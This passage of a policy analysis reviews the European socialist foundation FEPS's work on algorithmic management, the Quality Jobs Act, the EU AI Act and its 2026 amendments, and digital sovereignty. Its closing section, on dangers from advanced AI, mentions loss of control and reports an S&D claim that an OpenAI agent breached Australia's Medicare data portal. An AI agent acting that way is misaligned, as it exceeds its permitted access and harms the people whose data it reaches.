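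Two more studies followed in autumn 2026. One covered public administration in the Nordic countries, and the other found no robust effect of AI on wages, employment or hours in Denmark. The Danish finding gives little support to fears of mass job losses, but it doesn't contradict the survey, since a job can get worse while its pay and hours stay the same. It also doesn't rule out losses in a smaller group, such as young people looking for a first job in an occupation that AI can partly do.

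### The law FEPS wants

Oosterwijk and his co-authors proposed a directive for ordinary workplaces, starting from the Platform Work Directive's chapter on algorithms. That chapter's rules on transparency, private data and human review would apply to employers in general, who would also have to consult workers' representatives before introducing a system. The proposal also draws on the platform rules' ban on systems that put "undue pressure" on workers. The ban addresses stress most directly, but courts would have to decide how much pressure is undue.

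The study recommends that employers pay for an outside expert, because a right to consultation is of little use to a shop steward who can't understand the software. In Sweden, a national agreement between unions and employers already lets local union representatives hire a consultant at the company's expense when a major change is coming. German works councils have a right to expert advice on AI, and Norway's main collective agreement recognises a "data shop steward".

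The Nordic partners worried that an EU law might weaken these agreements, so the study recommends a directive that leaves room for national bargaining.

Some of the recommendations need no new EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets governments write special data rules for employment and allow unions to bring complaints on their own initiative. The authors consider the employment rules important because an employee who needs the job can't freely refuse to hand over her data.

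### From the survey to the Quality Jobs Act

When the survey appeared, its authors saw broad agreement among policymakers that rules were needed, and the Commission had already ordered a large study of algorithmic management. On 16 October 2024, FEPS took the survey to the European Economic and Social Committee in Brussels for an event on whether the findings required EU action.

The formal steps began on 4 December 2025, when the European Commission opened its first consultation of unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, according to its timeline. The Parliament voted on AI at work the same month. EPRS (2026), from the Parliament's research service, lists algorithmic management among the subjects on which the Parliament has called for legislation. In January the European Trade Union Confederation devoted a section of its consultation reply to algorithmic management (ETUC 2026). In March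 the Economic and Social Committee adopted an opinion on how AI could strengthen workers' rights and improve job quality (EESC 2026).

The European Commission opened a second consultation on the Quality Jobs Act on 20 July 2026. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (European Commission, 2026) puts algorithmic management and AI first among five priority areas. The others are health and safety, subcontracting, the green and digital transitions, and enforcement. Angene (2026) cautioned in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five.

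The Parliament increased the pressure in October 2026. *Parliament Has Spoken* (Williams Jimenez, 2026) reports that MEPs voted by 413 to 210 to call for binding rules on psychosocial risks, which are features of work that can damage mental health. The report they adopted was by Estelle Ceulemans, the S&D coordinator who had been a guest at the launch of the Nordic programme's second round. Its demands include limits on algorithmic surveillance and risk assessments before major reorganisations of work, according to *Burnout* (Erne, 2026). FEPS wants similar measures, but so do trade unions, so the overlap is stronger evidence of shared aims and good access than of influence. The S&D group also held a conference that month as part of the wider campaign.

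Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped to have the Act adopted in early December. The Commission had not published it by 1 December 2026, and apparently still had not by 5 December. On 1 December, 800 workers rallied outside the Commission to demand a strong text. Their demands were about subcontracting and labour agencies, and the construction workers' federation EFBWW said the three union federations behind the rally would judge the Act on those points alone. Rules on algorithmic management therefore face competition from other union priorities as well as resistance from employers.

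Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026) reported that Susanna Salovaara, who runs the Brussels office of two Finnish union confederations, feared the political climate would weaken the rules. If the Commission adopted a proposal, that would only start the negotiations. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years to go from proposal to law, and governments then had two more years to apply it. At that pace, a directive proposed in December 2026 would reach workplaces at the end of 2031.

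### Employers' objections

Employers' federations have resisted new EU obligations on stress, the main harm FEPS cites in its argument for legal limits. Erne noted that BusinessEurope (the main EU employers' lobby) and others wanted every reference to new EU legislation removed from Ceulemans's report.

FEPS's own study gives them some support. It states that the problem is "not so much the existing rules themselves" as the failure to apply and enforce them. Employers who ignore their present duty to tell staff about monitoring could ignore a second one. The survey also did not compare workplaces under different legal rules, so it provides no direct evidence that a directive would help.

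Aloisi and De Stefano answer that enforcement alone would leave gaps. A company can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets, because data protection law was not written to govern the pace of work. The AI Act treats some employment systems as high-risk but does not cover software outside its definition of AI. A simple program that counts items per hour could fall outside that definition and still exhaust workers. Williams Jimenez points to two Commission peer reviews in which some governments considered general safety duties insufficient for psychosocial risks. These are good reasons for new rules on pace and workload, but less convincing reasons to repeat existing transparency duties.

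Jensen and colleagues did not study the software's benefits, but they accept that it may well achieve its purpose of getting more work done. Limits on speed could therefore reduce companies' output. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. The experiment was small, and it supports consultation rather than a legal limit on pace.

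Cost matters most to smaller companies, and a new law would affect many of them. In an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies already used AI or algorithmic management. For rules on psychosocial risks, Williams Jimenez suggests giving smaller companies simpler assessment tools, less paperwork and advice before penalties, instead of exempting them. The same approach could work for rules on management software, since an employee's stress does not depend on the size of the company.

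## The AI Act, large technology firms and digital sovereignty

The EU's AI Act already covers some of the software in FEPS's workplace studies. It applies to artificial intelligence in every sector and imposes stricter duties where the possible harm is greater. The S&D group helped to write it. FEPS published commentary on the Act, but since 2024 it has written more about Europe's dependence on American technology companies.

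### What the Act requires

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Developers may sell high-risk systems, but they must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must be transparent, so that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no specific duties on the remaining systems, which make up most AI.

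General-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, do not fit this scheme, because the same model can write a poem or sort job applications. The Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter for them. Every developer must document its model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

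These rules have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) points out that only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption that they comply. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for these models.

For workers, the most important part of the AI Act is its list of high-risk uses. The list includes software for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring performance, and for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An employer must put a competent person in charge of overseeing such a system and must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using it. The Act also allows the EU, national governments and collective agreements to protect workers better than it does, which leaves room for the separate workplace law that FEPS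 wants.

### What Benifei claimed and what became law

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the S&D group, was one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's negotiations. On 14 June 2023 the Parliament approved its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei explained that position the next day in The Progressive Post's *Tightening the guardrails for AI* (2023). The table compares his description with the Act the EU adopted in 2024.

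| Subject | Benifei's description, June 2023 | The Act of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | A complete ban, which also rules out its use for border defence | A ban on police use with three exceptions; border control areas do not count as public places |
| Identification from recordings | Only for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation | Possible for any criminal offence; an administrative authority can also authorise it |
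| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A duty for anyone who uses a high-risk system on people | A duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems |
| AI at work | A duty to involve unions in an agreement and to inform workers | A duty to inform workers and their representatives |
| Foundation models | Risk checks for all of them | Documentation for most; risk checks for the most capable |
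| European AI Office | A body independent of the Commission | A part of the Commission |

Biometric identification means recognising people by their face or another physical feature. Under the final text, police may do this live to find missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, or to locate suspects of certain serious crimes. They normally need authorisation beforehand, and their country must have passed a law permitting it. These are real restrictions, but far from the ban Benifei described. *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence*, the S&D Group's statement on the final deal, lists the group's achievements and leaves out biometric identification.

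The same statement overstated what the S&D group had won on impact assessments. According to the statement, "companies using high-risk AI systems" would have to identify the risks to the people affected, but most private companies are exempt. A public hospital that uses software to rank job applicants must carry out the assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same software for the same purpose does not have to. The group did get the assessment into the law, but not for most private employers, whose workplaces FEPS has studied most.

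The change to the workplace rules was just as large. Employers who have to seek an agreement must at least listen to objections, whereas a duty to inform lets them announce a decision they have already made. After the deal, Benifei acknowledged that the Act could not fully address AI at work and called for a specific EU law. This was about six months before FEPS published its Nordic survey, so the survey cannot have given him the idea.

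His 2023 article was part of a dossier in FEPS's magazine, The Progressive Post. The dossier's introduction, *Regulating AI*, presented the vote as a chance for the EU to become a "global rule setter in tech" again. Of the other two articles, one dealt with innovation and human rights, and the other with workers' interests against those of "Big Tech oligarchs". All three articles appeared after the Parliament had settled its position. Ivana Bartoletti's introductory book for FEPS, *A Digital Union based on European values*, came out on 12 June 2024, after the Parliament had approved the final Act. Going by these dates, FEPS gave politicians a place to present and defend their positions. It may have advised them privately before that, but the publications are no evidence of it.

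### Loopholes and burdens

Critics on the left and in digital rights groups objected to the exceptions for police and to the exclusion of national security. Another complaint is that developers can themselves exempt a system on the official high-risk list by judging that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The Parliament had itself asked for a test of significant risk, as Benifei explains in his article.

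Defenders of the exemption reply that without it, a program that sorts application forms by date could face the same duties as one that rejects applicants. The Act also limits the exemption, since any listed system that profiles people stays high-risk. That should cover most software that scores employees. It is less clear whether a simple scheduling tool is exempt, and its developer makes the first judgement.

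Liberals and industry have the opposite complaint. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for overregulation and for placing excessive requirements on high-risk systems. The Commission usually answers that most AI systems pose little or no risk and therefore escape these duties, but the duties still apply to a small company whose only product screens CVs, because the Act classes that use as high-risk.

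Companies had a better argument about timing. The Act relies on technical standards to specify how developers can meet its general requirements. The European standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, a company could spend a lot on compliance and still not know whether it had done enough.

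### The 2026 changes

The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. Caroli (2026) reported in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that negotiators reached a deal at 4.30 a.m. on 7 May 2026. This time the Parliament's two lead negotiators came from the centre-right and the liberals. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

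The rules for high-risk employment systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as will the employer's duty to inform workers' representatives. The rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. The omnibus kept the ban on emotion recognition at work, which has applied since February 2025. It also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which has been in force since 2 December 2026.

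Another change weakened companies' duty to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, a duty the S&D group had counted among its successes in 2023. Companies must still promote such knowledge, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that they no longer have to guarantee a particular level.

The omnibus also took machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, to avoid overlap with existing law on machine safety. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) illustrate the risk with a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker. If the system keeps no record, nobody can establish whether the sensors or the training data caused the failure. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the machinery rules.

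Few people outside the institutions were satisfied. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found that industry considered the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. The digital rights network EDRi argued in *AI Omnibus deal* that the Commission should have supplied guidance and standards on time instead of reopening the law. That criticism is fair, but the standards were still missing by the spring of 2026, and a short delay was easier to justify than the changes to the law's substance.

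The S&D group's account of its role is hard to reconcile with its vote. In its press release of 22 October, *S&Ds on AI governance* (2026), the group said it had "opposed deregulation disguised as simplification" in the omnibus. But 114 of its members voted for the final text, 4 against and 11 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most of the Greens also voted in favour. The main opposition on the left came from The Left group, where 31 of the 41 members who took part voted against. The S&D group may have fought parts of the proposal during the negotiations and then accepted a compromise. Its October statement also rejected "any attempt to re-open the AI Act", although most of its members had voted four months earlier for a law that reopened it.

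FEPS defended regulation in general terms. In its newsletter eight days before the vote, it urged progressives to use regulation as a tool but did not mention the omnibus.

### Building a European alternative

Even a well-enforced AI Act would leave European companies and governments dependent on foreign suppliers. In December 2024, FEPS and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung published *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem* (Bria, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), a study on how to reduce this dependence. In her chapter, the innovation economist Francesca Bria estimates that Europe imports more than 80 per cent of its digital products and services. She proposes a "EuroStack", a set of European technologies from chips and cloud computing to AI. Public institutions would buy European products to create a market for them, and a European fund would support open digital tools.

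Other contributors had different priorities. Johnny Ryan wanted the Commission to enforce its existing digital laws properly. Sophie Bloemen proposed running infrastructure as a digital commons, with control shared among the people who use it. Fabian Ferrari, José van Dijck and Antal van den Bosch wanted conditions on public investment in AI so that it served the public interest.

Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack*, which summarises a separate report, puts the cost of a EuroStack at about €300 billion by 2035, or around €30 billion a year for a decade, starting with a €10 billion technology fund. Much of that money could go to products that customers do not want. Bria points to Airbus, which European governments backed in the 1960s and which now has more than half of the world market for commercial aircraft. Airbus shows that patient public investment can work, but it sells to a limited number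 of airlines, whereas a European cloud would have to win over thousands of companies whose software already runs on Amazon or Microsoft. The study's editors also advise against trying to match the AI spending of the large American companies.

### Rikap's public system

In *A Progressive Roadmap for Expanding European Digital Sovereignty*, the economist Rikap (2025) defines digital sovereignty as democratic control by states and their people over essential technologies, so replacing an American company with a European one would not be enough. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 65 per cent of the world's public cloud market. In her view, their power comes from running the marketplaces where other companies develop, sell and use software, as well as from owning data centres. The Commission's planned "AI factories" would provide computing power but no such marketplace.

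Her alternative has five parts:

- publicly owned data centres and other infrastructure
- a public marketplace for computing services
- open-source AI models and platforms
- a research agency inspired by CERN, the European physics laboratory, with social scientists on its staff from the start
- government purchasing, which would go exclusively through the new system

Private companies could sell services on top of the public platforms. The system could start in one sector, such as health care. Its governing bodies would include trade unions and civil society organisations.

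Rikap also wants large technology companies to share data they collect in Europe. Governments would hold a "golden share" in their European subsidiaries, which would let them outvote other shareholders in certain situations and inspect algorithms before release. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down several national golden shares because they restricted the free movement of capital, and it might well object to these for the same reason.

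The roadmap calls the costs "substantial" but gives no total. Rikap suggests that taxes on digital services or levies on data could cover part of them. Such taxes might have to grow considerably, since in one of her own examples the province of Buenos Aires raised $14.5 million from its digital tax between 2021 and 2024.

The main objection to a public system is that Europe could encourage competition instead. Rikap answers that some services are natural monopolies, which one provider can supply more efficiently than several. A search engine improves as more people use it, so a new rival starts far behind. Breaking up a large company might not help, because the separate parts could still share data. This argument is strong for search but weaker for AI models, since Rikap herself names OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Meta as developers. She would reply that they still depend on the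 big clouds to reach customers, but that dependence is a reason to regulate or replace the clouds, not to put the models under public control.

Exclusive purchasing could also leave hospitals and schools stuck with a public system that is worse than its competitors. Europe would still depend on Nvidia for chip design and TSMC for chip manufacturing, and Rikap sees little chance of catching up with either in the short or medium term. She suggests that Europeans buy chips together to get better terms.

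Rikap's evidence is also uneven. She writes that the International Criminal Court's work stopped completely after Microsoft closed its account at the US government's request, but the reports were about the chief prosecutor's email, and Microsoft denied having suspended services to the court. She also relies on the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.53 per cent over ten years. He based it on studies of much weaker models than today's. If AI turns out to be more useful than Rikap expects, Europe would lose more by limiting it to "socially necessary uses", as she proposes, but depending on foreign suppliers would also become more dangerous.

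### Democracy and schools

*Algorithmic Rule*, a book from November 2025, is about what happens when public authorities let software make decisions. Its editors write in Social Europe's *When Algorithms Undermine Democracy* that they draw on Swedish cases in which democratic oversight had become impossible. According to FEPS (2025), the book includes guidelines for buying software, ways for citizens and workers to influence it, and examples of local governments that use open-source programming. FEPS presented the book at an event where trade unionists met MEPs to discuss the expected proposal on workplace AI.

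These ideas require skilled staff as well as new purchasing rules, because open code is of little use to a town council that has nobody who can read it. Human officials also make arbitrary decisions, and a well-documented program can be easier to check than a caseworker's judgement. The case for public control is strongest where an authority cannot explain why its software refused someone a benefit.

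In *The Open Future and Its Enemies*, published in April 2026, Nemitz, Pfeffer and Pfeffer argue that people shape the future through imagination and public debate, and that leaving decisions to automated systems puts this freedom at risk. They call for smart regulation, consistent enforcement of EU law, decentralisation and digital sovereignty. They also stress the technical limits of AI. That part of the argument has dated quickly, but their concern about power does not depend on it, since a small group of companies would gain more power from capable systems than from flawed ones.

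Rikap applied her approach to primary and secondary schools in a policy brief of 4 November 2026. She worries that technology companies supply teaching software and also shape what children learn about AI. Google, for example, has agreements with India and the African Union Commission to train teachers and students, partly on its own products. FEPS's *Education in times of AI and Big EdTech* proposes a "public-led, democratic and community-centred" set of educational technologies as the alternative. Schools that want help now may object that commercial tools already exist, while a public system would take years to build and need money that could go to teachers.

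### From FEPS to the party

FEPS presented both of Rikap's papers to the S&D group's Digital Europe working group in the Parliament, the roadmap on 2 September 2025 and the education brief on the day it came out. In June 2026 the S&D group published its own "progressive roadmap" for public digital infrastructure. Agence Europe's *S&D group in European Parliament wants “European ownership criteria”* reported that it called for long-term funding and for trusted European platforms "under democratic public governance".

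The similar title and the emphasis on democratic public control make this the best sign of FEPS's influence in its work on technology companies. The match is only partial, because the group's demand for European ownership criteria is closer to Bria's proposal that governments buy European, while Rikap warned against policies based only on where a technology comes from. Many other organisations were also arguing for digital sovereignty by then, so the group could have found the idea elsewhere.

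FEPS took part in the PES congress in Amsterdam in October 2025, about six weeks after it presented the roadmap. Whether the party's digital resolutions adopted any of Rikap's proposals is unconfirmed.

### Dangers from advanced AI itself

Most of FEPS's digital work is about who controls AI and who benefits from it. Rikap points to a few large companies allied with their governments, while Nemitz and colleagues focus on an alliance between technology companies and the far right. FEPS gives much less attention to the possibility that an AI system could escape its developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon.

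The introduction to the 2023 dossier was a brief exception, mentioning fears of an unchecked arms race in AI development. Another came in June 2026, when FEPS promoted a dossier called "The red queen's race" with the warning that AI was advancing faster than people could understand it. But the magazine's AI articles in May 2026 included pieces on childhood, peace negotiations and a possible investment bubble.

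The AI Act goes further than FEPS's publications on this point. Its code of practice calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and losing control of a system. The S&D group has also moved in this direction. In an October press release, it said that an AI agent developed by OpenAI had breached the Australian government's Medicare data portal in June. The group called for a global forum including the United States and China, and for the return of the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

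In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Benifei talks to Jahangir (2026) about the gaps left by the directive's withdrawal. One is the question of who is responsible when a system does damage during testing, before anyone has sold it. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it is a poor remedy for harm so large that no company could pay for it.

Public ownership would not remove these dangers either. Rikap wants a public agency to work at the frontier of AI and keep its basic models open source, partly so that companies cannot take control of them. Once the agency has published a model, it cannot recall the copies, and Rikap proposes no test for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.
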